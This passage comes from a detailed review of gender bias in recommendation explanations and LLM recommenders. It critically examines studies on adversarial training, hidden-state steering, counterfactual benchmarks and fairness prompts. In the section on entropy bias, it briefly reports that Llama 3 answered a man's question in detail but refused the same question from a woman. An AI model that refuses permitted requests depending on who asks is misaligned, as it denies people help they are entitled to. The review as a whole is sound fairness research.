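The researchers also recruited people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare pairs of explanations for film recommendations. One explanation in each pair was for the real user and the other was for a counterfactual user of the other gender. Raters scored each explanation from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely") on three qualities. The researchers collected 150 valid questionnaires each for PETER and COFFEE.

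| Quality | Difference within a pair, PETER → COFFEE | Average score, PETER → COFFEE |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 0.85 → 0.57 | 2.64 → 2.67 |
| Detail | 0.82 → 0.64 | 2.52 → 2.38 |
| Helpfulness | 0.89 → 0.58 | 2.59 → 2.56 |

COFFEE made the two explanations seem more alike to readers, and average scores changed little. Nobody rated text from the adversarial baseline, so there is no human evidence on explanations written from cleaned embeddings. It's also unclear how the researchers produced the counterfactual explanations for PETER, which has no gender token to switch.

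Some of the difference within a pair is probably random, because the generator picks each word at random from the five most likely candidates. Two explanations for the same person would also differ. This randomness also affects the automatic measure of counterfactual fairness. On games, COFFEE-NT's average coverage for an individual user still differed by 1.15 features between the two tokens, although the differences almost cancelled out across each group.

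Each of those averages came from only three explanations. If coverage varied between explanations with a standard deviation of 2 features, two such averages would differ by about 1.3 on average even if the token had no effect.

Wang and colleagues also report that increasing λ to 0.5 on films reduced the individual difference by 77% and lowered BERTScore by about 3%. But they give the starting difference as 12.42 features for that test and 1.47 in their main film results, so the 77% is hard to interpret.

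### How did the researchers know users' gender?

The Amazon data contain only users' names, so the researchers inferred gender from these with a program called gender-guesser and discarded anyone it couldn't confidently label as male or female. The results therefore compare people with typically male names to people with typically female names.

*Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* tested this program on 5,779 academic authors whose gender had already been looked up. The program left 20% of the names unclassified and mislabelled 2.6% of the rest. Errors at that rate would make the measured gap about 6% smaller than the real one, if they were unrelated to how much detail people write. The real gap on games would then be about 1.26, compared with the measured 1.18. But Amazon users can choose nicknames, so the program may do worse on them than on academics.

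Errors are also more common for some groups than others. *What's in a Name?* describes a survey that compared the genders reported by 19,924 authors of social science articles with those assigned by genderize.io, another popular tool. The tool was wrong 4.6% of the time overall, but it misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men, and Chinese women 43% of the time. It was wrong about every non-binary person because it offers only two answers. The COFFEE experiments also use only two genders, although the method could handle more than two groups.

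### Should gender stay in the model?

Wang and colleagues object to removing gender entirely because it is entangled with preferences that users may want an explanation to reflect, such as an interest in a game's story. COFFEE is meant to let the content vary with gender while keeping the quality equal.

The lower BERTScores after adversarial removal fit this objection but don't establish it. Both text scores measure how similar an explanation is to the user's own review. Women's reviews were less detailed, so giving women more detail makes the text less like what they wrote, even if they would prefer it. Adversarial training can also damage a model for reasons unrelated to gender. A better test would be to ask users which explanation they find more useful.

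*Unlocking the Potential of Large Language Models for Explainable Recommendations* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence that personal details improve explanations. It describes LLMXRec, a system in which a conventional recommender picks an item and a language model explains the choice. The prompts contained a user's film history, with or without their age, gender and occupation. Explanations that used these details were preferred in 85.1% of comparisons, but the judge was another language model. The three details also appeared together, so gender may have contributed nothing.

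The main reply to the objection is that keeping gender in the model creates a privacy risk. COFFEE needs a gender label whenever it writes for a user, so a company has to collect or guess that label and store it. Anyone with access to the system can then read the user's gender from the token without training an attacker. On films, where COFFEE had no adversary, the preference vectors may reveal gender too.

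A possible compromise is to use gender labels only during training and switch off the token afterwards. The researchers tried this only without the fairness reward.

Deleting the label doesn't guarantee privacy either, because a language model may guess gender from a user's history. Luo and colleagues tested three models on film histories, and the models guessed correctly for 67% to 78% of users. That may be little better than always answering "man", which would be right for 71.7% of users in the larger MovieLens-1M dataset.

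A model's guesses about a user's gender can also be wrong. In *The LLM Wears Prada*, the model Gemma 3 mistook one male shopper for a woman because he had bought personal care products, as had 17.2% of the men in the data.

### Explanations from current language models

Many newer systems describe the user to the generator in words. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) describes generators that are prompted with the user's history and profile and the item's features. Cleaning a user embedding can't affect a generator that never receives one, so we can use these systems to check whether gender differences persist in newer text, but not whether removing gender from an embedding would help.

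LLMXRec was an early example. Its designers counted the words in explanations of film recommendations and found that every model wrote more for women:

| Model | Words for men | Words for women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 79.0 | 85.3 | 6.3 |
| ChatGLM | 79.0 | 84.6 | 5.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.6 | 86.3 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4 | 75.6 | 76.6 | 1.0 |
| LLMXRec (fine-tuned LLaMA) | 69.7 | 72.5 | 2.8 |

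This is the opposite of what happened with PETER. One likely reason is that PETER learned from users' own reviews, and men's reviews were more detailed. These models had no such reviews to copy. The prompts stated the user's gender, but the viewing histories and recommended films also differed, so the extra words may have nothing to do with the stated gender. Longer explanations also don't necessarily mention more features.

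Research on fairness in LLM recommenders rarely measures the wording of explanations. Ma and colleagues name generated explanations as a source of bias in their June 2026 survey, but the four kinds of fairness test they describe all concern which items the system recommends or how useful those recommendations are. Evidence on wording has to come from related tasks.

In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to justify decisions about job applicants, patients, borrowers and defendants. Each prompt stated the decision, and the prompts in a pair differed only in personal details, such as a name that suggested gender, race or religion. Each model received 80 pairs, for a total of 400 comparisons.

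The two justifications in each pair differed by 29.9 words on average, and Veldanda found statistically significant differences on all eight measures. But these tests don't account for which group got more. An absolute difference can't be negative, so the average will be above zero whenever changing a name changes the text at all. Without pairs of names from the same group for comparison, we can't tell how much of the difference is related to gender or race.

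The signed differences are more informative. Justifications about women were 17.3 words longer than those about men and gave 1.25 more distinct reasons, with no significant difference in tone. Those about Muslims gave 1.55 fewer reasons than those about Christians. Differences by race were not significant. These results are tentative, because only four of the 25 comparisons were significant and about one would be expected by chance. The women were also the subjects of the text rather than its readers, so the extra length doesn't serve them as a longer film explanation might serve its reader.

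Veldanda then told the two models with the largest differences to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equally detailed explanations. Neither instruction significantly reduced differences in length, tone or complexity. He suggests that the differences may come from training, so that prompts can't remove them. Much of what he measured may also have been ordinary variation between two texts, which an instruction to be fair wouldn't reduce.

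*Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025) used real questions from users and found no large, systematic difference between men and women in how much information the answers contained. Some individual answers were still unequal. For example, Llama 3 gave higher salary ranges when questions were attributed to men, and in one case it answered the man's question in detail but refused the woman's.

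### Training the text directly

Like COFFEE, a newer method leaves gender in the input and trains the model to write more equal text. *Pareto-Guided Teacher Alignment for Fair Personalized Text Generation* (Islam, June 2026) applied it to persuasive messages about climate change and vaccination. An earlier audit, *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026), found that personalising such messages can magnify stereotypes about the people they address.

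The prompts state the reader's gender, age group, region and a theme. In the fullest version, training has four steps:

1. A small language model writes a message for each prompt, and a larger model revises it. Some revisions treat a man's and a woman's message together, so that they match in tone, certainty and formality but still suit their readers.
2. A filter rejects revisions that don't improve fairness enough, or that make the message much less personal or worse on another fairness measure.
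3. From the rest, the system keeps those on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other revision is at least as good on every measure and better on one. A weighted score picks the winner.
4. The small model trains on the winners. It can then train on pairs of better and worse revisions to learn which to prefer.

Islam compared nine versions of this training. Here are the gender results for three that used the larger model. Lower is better for the first two measures. The third is a classifier's score for how well a message suits its intended reader.

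| Topic | Version | Gap in persuasive style | Gap in formality | Personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | No fairness training | 0.833 | 0.071 | 0.954 |
| Climate | Messages revised separately | 0.747 | 0.024 | 0.925 |
| Climate | Messages revised in pairs | 0.877 | 0.039 | 0.958 |
| Climate | Trained on preferences | 0.759 | 0.007 | 0.947 |
| Vaccination | No fairness training | 0.844 | 0.035 | 0.959 |
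| Vaccination | Messages revised separately | 0.822 | 0.017 | 0.913 |
| Vaccination | Messages revised in pairs | 0.747 | 0.007 | 0.962 |
| Vaccination | Trained on preferences | 0.927 | 0.045 | 0.950 |

Training on preferences cut the formality gap by 90% on climate, but on vaccination it increased the gaps in both formality and persuasive style. Revising messages in pairs worked best on vaccination, where it reduced both gaps and slightly improved personalisation, but on climate it widened the gap in persuasive style. Revising messages separately reduced both gaps on both topics but lost the most personalisation.

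These results support part of Wang and colleagues' objection, since making text more equal can make it less personal, but they also show that it doesn't have to. Each version generated only one message per prompt, with 120 pairs of men and women for climate and 100 for vaccination, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Automatic classifiers produced most of the scores, and no readers judged the messages.

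The benefits also don't transfer reliably to another model. When Islam repeated the vaccination experiment with Gemma 2 as the small model, six of the seven versions widened the gender gap in formality and one narrowed it.

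## When the recommender is a language model, does editing its hidden states change its output?

An LLM recommender reads a prompt and computes a vector, called a hidden state, for each token (a word or part of a word) at every layer, so it has no single user embedding to clean. Engineers can change the hidden states by adding trained vectors to the prompt, or by steering, which edits them directly while the model runs. Both methods can make gender harder to detect inside the model. But in the most direct test of steering on recommendations, the lists for women and men became less alike.

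### Adversarial training for a language model

In *UP5* (2023), Hua, Ge and colleagues brought adversarial training to LLM recommenders, apparently for the first time. They started from P5, a language model with about 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Its prompts identify users and films only by number, so P5 never sees anyone's gender. The researchers tested in three ways whether it had learned gender anyway:

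1. They asked P5 in words for a user's gender, sometimes after giving it the answers for other users.
2. They trained a soft prompt, a series of vectors that takes the place of a written question and that training can adjust freely.
3. They trained a classifier on the hidden states of the tokens that make up the user's number.

The table gives the AUC of each method on MovieLens-1M.

| Method | Gender | Age | Occupation |
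|---|---|---|---|
| Written question, with viewing history | 0.503 | 0.501 | 0.500 |
| Soft prompt | 0.708 | 0.646 | 0.565 |
| Classifier | 0.747 | 0.674 | 0.535 |

P5's answers to written questions were no better than chance, perhaps because it had learned from numbers rather than descriptions of people. But the other two methods show that its hidden states contained gender information, so asking a model about a user is a poor test of what it has learned.

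To hide an attribute, Hua and colleagues leave P5 unchanged and put trained vectors, which they call a counterfactually fair prompt, in front of its input. As in earlier adversarial systems, an adversary is trained to predict the attribute, here from the average hidden state of the user's number, and the added vectors are trained to make it fail. A second set of vectors helps P5 produce the right film. The shortest prompts contain about 92,000 numbers, less than 0.1% of P5's parameters, so storing one for each attribute takes little space. When a user wants to hide several attributes, a small network combines the separate prompts.

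The researchers then had P5 pick the film a user actually watched from a list that also contained 100 random films.

| Attribute removed | AUC | Right film first, user number only | Right film first, with viewing history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.747 → 0.542 | 20.6% → 16.4% | 30.3% → 26.8% |
| Age | 0.674 → 0.529 | 20.6% → 21.2% | 30.3% → 31.2% |
| Occupation | 0.565 → 0.500 | 20.6% → 21.0% | 30.3% → 31.7% |

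Removing gender reduced the number of correct first choices by between a tenth and a fifth. Removing age or occupation seems to have improved accuracy, but the added vectors also received extra training in recommendation, which the original P5 did not. A version trained with the same vectors but no adversary would show how much removal itself affects accuracy.

The low AUCs also apply only to the hidden states of the user's number, which are all the adversary reads. P5 can use every hidden state when it recommends a film, including those of the films the user has watched. Gender could still affect the recommendation through these, much as it returned through the neighbourhood summary in FairGo. Hua and colleagues didn't test whether the recommended films revealed gender.

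The researchers also tested a weaker adversary by training a prompt on insurance data to hide marital status from the soft-prompt method instead of the classifier. The soft prompt's AUC fell to about 0.5, but the classifier could still predict marital status. The paper doesn't specify whether the main results come from a newly trained classifier or from the adversary itself, so the true leakage may be higher.

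P5 outputs a film's number, so these experiments don't test the effect on generated prose. Hua and colleagues left explanations to future work, and no published follow-up seems to have used their prompts when generating explanations.

### Comparing hidden states with recommendations

FairGap, the benchmark introduced in *Fair on the Surface?* in August 2026, measures both the hidden states and the recommendations. Each prompt lists up to 20 films, books or games that a real user liked, summarises their genres and asks for ten new titles. The prompts come in counterfactual pairs that differ in one sentence, which describes the user as a woman or a man, in their 20s or 50s, or Black or white. The researchers tested six open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Mistral, Qwen, Llama and Dolphin families.

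Output shift measures how much the two lists differ, giving more weight to the top places. Suppose a model recommends films A, B and C when the prompt says "woman", and A, C and D when it says "man":

| Places compared | Titles in common | Share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First two | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| First three | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

The weighted average of the shares is 0.73, so the output shift is 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. Identical lists should score 0, and lists with no title in common score 1. The paper's printed formula leaves out the division by the total weight, so it would give two identical lists of ten titles a score of 0.349. Some reported scores are as low as 0.074, so the researchers presumably used a corrected version.

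Internal shift measures the angle between the hidden states at the end of the two prompts. It is one minus the cosine of that angle, averaged over four layers, with more weight given to layers where a linear probe predicts the attribute well. A score of 0.001 corresponds to an angle of about 2.6 degrees.

Here is the average output shift across the six models:

| Data | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
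| Films | 0.453 | 0.631 | 0.707 |
| Books | 0.684 | 0.817 | 0.836 |
| Games | 0.676 | 0.582 | 0.406 |

A single sentence about the user can evidently change much of the list. But a large change doesn't show which group got better recommendations, or whether either did. The researchers measure how well the lists match each user's favourite genres, but they report only the absolute difference within each pair, not its direction.

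How much a user's hidden states changed was only weakly related to how much their recommendation list changed, with an average correlation between 0.04 and 0.22 depending on the data and attribute. The researchers emphasized users whose hidden states changed a lot while their lists stayed similar, because testing only the lists would miss them. For one Llama model, 20% of film users fit this pattern when the stated gender changed.

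That share is less informative than it looks because the cut-offs for "a lot" and "similar" come from the data, and the procedure rejects any that leave the category empty. When the researchers used medians instead, the share was 23.4%, compared with the 25% expected if the two measures were unrelated.

Internal shift also depends on where researchers measure it. In the same Llama model, it was 0.040 at the words "a woman" or "a man", 0.007 at the end of the prompt and 0.00005 when averaged over the whole prompt. Its correlation with output shift also changed sign.

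*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) provides better evidence that hidden differences matter. It identifies a direction in the models' hidden states that represents a person's expertise. In a hiring task, steering along that direction changed how often the models chose to hire. Signals that influence hiring differed by race and gender even when the decisions did not directly show these differences.

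### Deleting the gender direction

FairGap then tried to remove gender by steering. For each layer, it averaged the hidden states over all the "woman" prompts and over all the "man" prompts, and took the difference as the gender direction. It chose the five layers where the two averages differed most in angle. In those layers, it removed the gender direction from each hidden state with the plain linear projection described earlier, without the kernelised features. It applied the projection while the model read the prompt but not while the model wrote the list.

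| Model and data | Internal shift | Output shift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 0.00324 → 0.00194 | 0.381 → 0.588 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 0.00683 → 0.00092 | 0.400 → 0.499 |
| Qwen3-32B, films | 0.00108 → 0.00014 | 0.359 → 0.764 |

In Qwen3-32B, internal shift fell nearly eightfold while output shift more than doubled. If the overlap were the same at every depth of the list, the share of titles common to the lists for women and men would have fallen from 64% to 24%.

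These three runs, all for gender, are the only measurements of steering in the paper. A summary table lists six results, but the other three are labelled as estimates, and the appendix cited for the estimation method doesn't describe it. In the same table, the paper recommends better prompts over steering. The figures for prompts can't show that prompts work better, because they are all 5% to 6% below the baseline, even in the rows labelled as real measurements, and the caption describes a 5% reduction as an estimate. The prompts were also optimised for accuracy, with no instruction to be fair.

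According to the paper, the test users were not used to calculate the gender direction. But the film results cover all 6,040 users in MovieLens-1M, so the direction may come partly from the same people. This could exaggerate the fall in internal shift, though it wouldn't explain why the lists became less alike.

### Why might the lists have diverged?

The edit may delete much more than gender. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and the first is its position along the gender direction. The "woman" prompt gives (10.5, 3) and the "man" prompt gives (9.5, 3). Setting the first number to zero turns both into (0, 3). The two states differed by only 1, but the edit moves each by about 10, and later layers may never have received such an input in training.

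An alternative is to set the first number to the average of the two, which gives (10, 3) for both prompts. This edit, known as affine editing or clamping, removes the same difference but barely moves either state. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), a study of hiring decisions, describes it. The FairGap paper doesn't test it or report how large the shared part was in Qwen.

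A disrupted model could easily produce more varied lists. The experiments used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most likely next token. If many titles become almost equally likely, a tiny remaining difference between two prompts can decide which title comes first. Each title then affects the next, so the lists can diverge quickly.

The paper doesn't report two checks that would help test this explanation. The first is to delete a random direction of the same kind. If output shift rises just as much, the cause is general damage and has little to do with gender. The second is to measure how well the steered lists match users' tastes.

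The researchers also didn't measure how much the lists vary for reasons unrelated to identity. They didn't rerun identical prompts, although with greedy decoding those should give nearly identical lists. A better control would be to change the wording without changing the meaning, for example from "The user is a woman" to "The user is female". If the lists still changed a lot, much of the output shift would reflect sensitivity to wording.

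There is some reason to expect that editing a language model's hidden states will change its output. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites evidence that bias often shifts or reverses after minimal changes to a prompt. In FairGap's test of four ways to describe a younger and an older user, the output shift for a Llama model ranged from 0.469 to 0.643.

Gender may also still affect the output through the unedited layers. The edit covers only five layers, and the prompt still contains the words "a woman" or "a man". While writing the list, the model can attend to the prompt in the other layers, where the direction is still present.

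In this experiment, deleting the sentence would solve the problem, because the two prompts would then be identical and so would the lists. Identity-masked generation, described earlier, takes this approach. Steering would be more useful when the model infers gender from a user's history, which can't be deleted without losing information about the user's tastes. FairGap doesn't test that case, because both prompts in a pair contain the same history.

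### Steering towards a stated identity

Steering worked much better in *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), by Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, but for a different purpose. They wanted models to retain what users had said about themselves. A model may, for example, treat a man as a woman because he talks about clothing design, even if he introduced himself as a man.

They built 14,000 conversations from templates and ran them with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. A simulated user either stated their age, gender, race or economic status, or gave no such information. Over six further turns, the user asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or jokes about their character. In some conversations these topics matched a stereotype of one group.

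To see what the model had inferred, the researchers used four measures:

- A linear probe predicted the user's group from the hidden states.
- Surprisal showed which group the model considered most likely to complete the sentence "I think the gender of this user is".
- A direct question asked "What is my gender?"
- Five indirect questions asked for things such as a short biography with pronouns or a story about the user's hobby.

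Before steering, stereotyped topics affected the models' hidden states much more than they affected answers to direct questions. When users hadn't stated a group, the probe for Gemma predicted "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian topics, compared with 7.4% of neutral ones. When asked directly, models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. Even when users had stated their gender, the probe for Llama predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases.

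The researchers steered the model by adding the probe's weights for the stated group to the hidden states in ten layers while the model answered the test questions. The table shows how often each measure matched the user's stated gender when the topics suggested the other one.

| Model | Stated gender | Most likely by surprisal | Direct question | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Woman | 82% → 100% | 4% → 18% | 41% → 69% |
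| Gemma | Man | 51% → 100% | 7% → 10% | 46% → 81% |
| Llama | Woman | 71% → 100% | 98% → 98% | 54% → 87% |
| Llama | Man | 31% → 100% | 81% → 93% | 63% → 66% |
| OLMo | Woman | 74% → 100% | 0% → 59% | 26% → 92% |
| OLMo | Man | 86% → 100% | 0% → 52% | 32% → 83% |

Steering changed the text as well as the probabilities inside the model. It worked less well for non-binary users. In Llama, surprisal favoured their stated gender in only about 54% of conversations after steering, and correct answers to indirect questions fell from 69% to 62%. Neplenbroek and colleagues did not rerun the probes after steering, so they don't show how much stereotype information remained in the hidden states.

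The strength of the edit also affects the output. At the strength chosen for Gemma, the model wrote a fluent story about a man named Michael in his garden. At two and a half times that strength, it described him sitting in his "working son". At a still higher strength, it endlessly repeated phrases about a son.

### Steering towards "no information"

Testing the model on users who haven't stated a gender is more relevant to fair recommendation. The researchers had also trained the probes to recognise introductions with no personal information, so they could steer the model towards "no information".

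The results were poor. Answers to direct questions hardly changed, because the models almost never named a group even before steering. Surprisal rose in some cases and fell in others. For OLMo, steering made "man" less likely after stereotypically male topics (the share of conversations fell from 95% to 52%) but made "woman" more likely after stereotypically female ones (from 74% to 99%).

Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude that, for indirect questions, steering generally made models mention the stereotyped group even more often, but their tables are more mixed. Across three models and 12 groups, mentions rose in 16 cases, fell in 16 and stayed the same in four. The increases were larger, averaging 3.9 percentage points compared with 1.7 for the decreases. Steering reduced gender stereotypes in Gemma, where mentions of women after stereotypically female topics fell from 40% to 35%. In OLMo,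 mentions of Black people after topics associated with them rose from 33% to 44%.

To see how the three kinds of steering differ, suppose the first number in a hidden state is positive for "woman" and negative for "man", and the second is high when the user has given no information. A man has been talking about hobbies associated with women, so his state is (0.8, 0).

| Edit | New state | Prediction of a linear probe |
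|---|---|---|
| None | (0.8, 0) | Woman |
| Add (−1, 0), towards "man" | (−0.2, 0) | Man |
| Add (0, 1), towards "no information" | (0.8, 1) | No information |
| Delete the first number | (0, 0) | No preference |

Steering towards "no information" changes the probe's prediction but leaves the first number at 0.8, so later layers can still use the stereotype and it may still appear in the text. Deleting the first number removes the stereotype, but in a real model this may also delete other information, as in the example of (10.5, 3) and (9.5, 3).

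The two studies also define success in opposite ways. Neplenbroek and colleagues wanted the text to reflect the user's gender, while FairGap scores are better when recommendations don't depend on it. A method that makes a model write "he" for men and "she" for women more reliably would probably increase the difference between the outputs for the two groups, so their success doesn't contradict the FairGap result. The "no information" test is closer to what FairGap measures, and steering was unreliable on that test too.

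Other work supports the view that finding a direction and removing it isn't enough. Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) observed in *DSO* that existing steering methods struggle to make outcomes equally likely for different groups. They use reinforcement learning to choose an edit by its effect on the model's behaviour, with a term to control the effect on performance. A similar method for recommendations could reward an edit for making lists equally useful to women and men, rather than judging it by how much it changes the hidden states.

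### Asking the model to be fair

Steering requires access to a model's hidden states, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give to outside developers. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* points out that prompt instructions are one of the few options left for their models.

In March 2026, Rotar and colleagues tested three such instructions on smaller open models. The first described the model as an unbiased recommender. The second told it to reflect on possible biases and be fair to every group. The third named the attribute, such as gender, that should not bias the recommendations. The models recommended five job or news titles to each of 300 users per dataset, based on ten items from the user's history.

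The prompts indicated the user's gender only through pronouns, asking for recommendations that might suit "her", "him" or "them". A neutral version used "this user" instead. For each pronoun, the researchers measured the share of titles its list had in common with the neutral list. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest shares.

| Data | Model | No instruction | Unbiased role | Reflect on bias | Gender named |
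|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Gemma | 0.061 | 0.167 | 0.173 | 0.180 |
| Jobs | Llama | 0.077 | 0.158 | 0.121 | 0.027 |
| Jobs | Mistral | 0.106 | 0.158 | 0.129 | 0.080 |
| News | Gemma | 0.223 | 0.265 | 0.134 | 0.195 |
| News | Llama | 0.138 | 0.125 | 0.068 | 0.091 |
| News | Mistral | 0.035 | 0.082 | 0.035 | 0.083 |

The instructions widened the gender gap in 10 of 18 cases and narrowed it in 7. On jobs, each of the three instructions nearly tripled Gemma's gap. The instruction that named gender worked best for Llama and Mistral on jobs, but it more than doubled Mistral's gap on news.

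The paper's headline improvement of 74% is for age, when Llama recommends jobs and is instructed to reflect on bias. It uses a related measure of how much overlap varies between groups. Accuracy in that setting fell by 11%, or by 29% if the column labels in the paper's accuracy table are correct, but the paper's text contradicts those labels and is consistent with 11%.

A small gap can also be misleading. If the list for every pronoun or age group shares no titles with the neutral list, all the overlaps are zero and so is the gap. The gaps for age on news were almost zero because mentioning the user's age group changed nearly every title.

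The instructions could also make models overcompensate. When the prompt said "her" and told the model not to be biased with regard to gender, the news titles contained disproportionately many words associated with women. Rotar and colleagues read the lists and found more news about women's achievements and women's sport, while the lists for "him" and "them" had hardly changed. Because the models wrote these titles themselves, this is evidence that an instruction about gender can make generated wording more gendered, though the evidence covers only headlines.

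Other ways of wording a prompt may have little effect on demographic bias. *Polarization by Default* (2026) examined how language models choose social media posts under six prompt styles. The style greatly changed which kinds of content the models preferred, but had much less effect on bias related to the posts' authors. Most of that bias came through post features correlated with the authors' characteristics, so the researchers expect it to persist even if those characteristics are hidden. The same may be true of users whose viewing history reveals their gender, although the study didn't test this.
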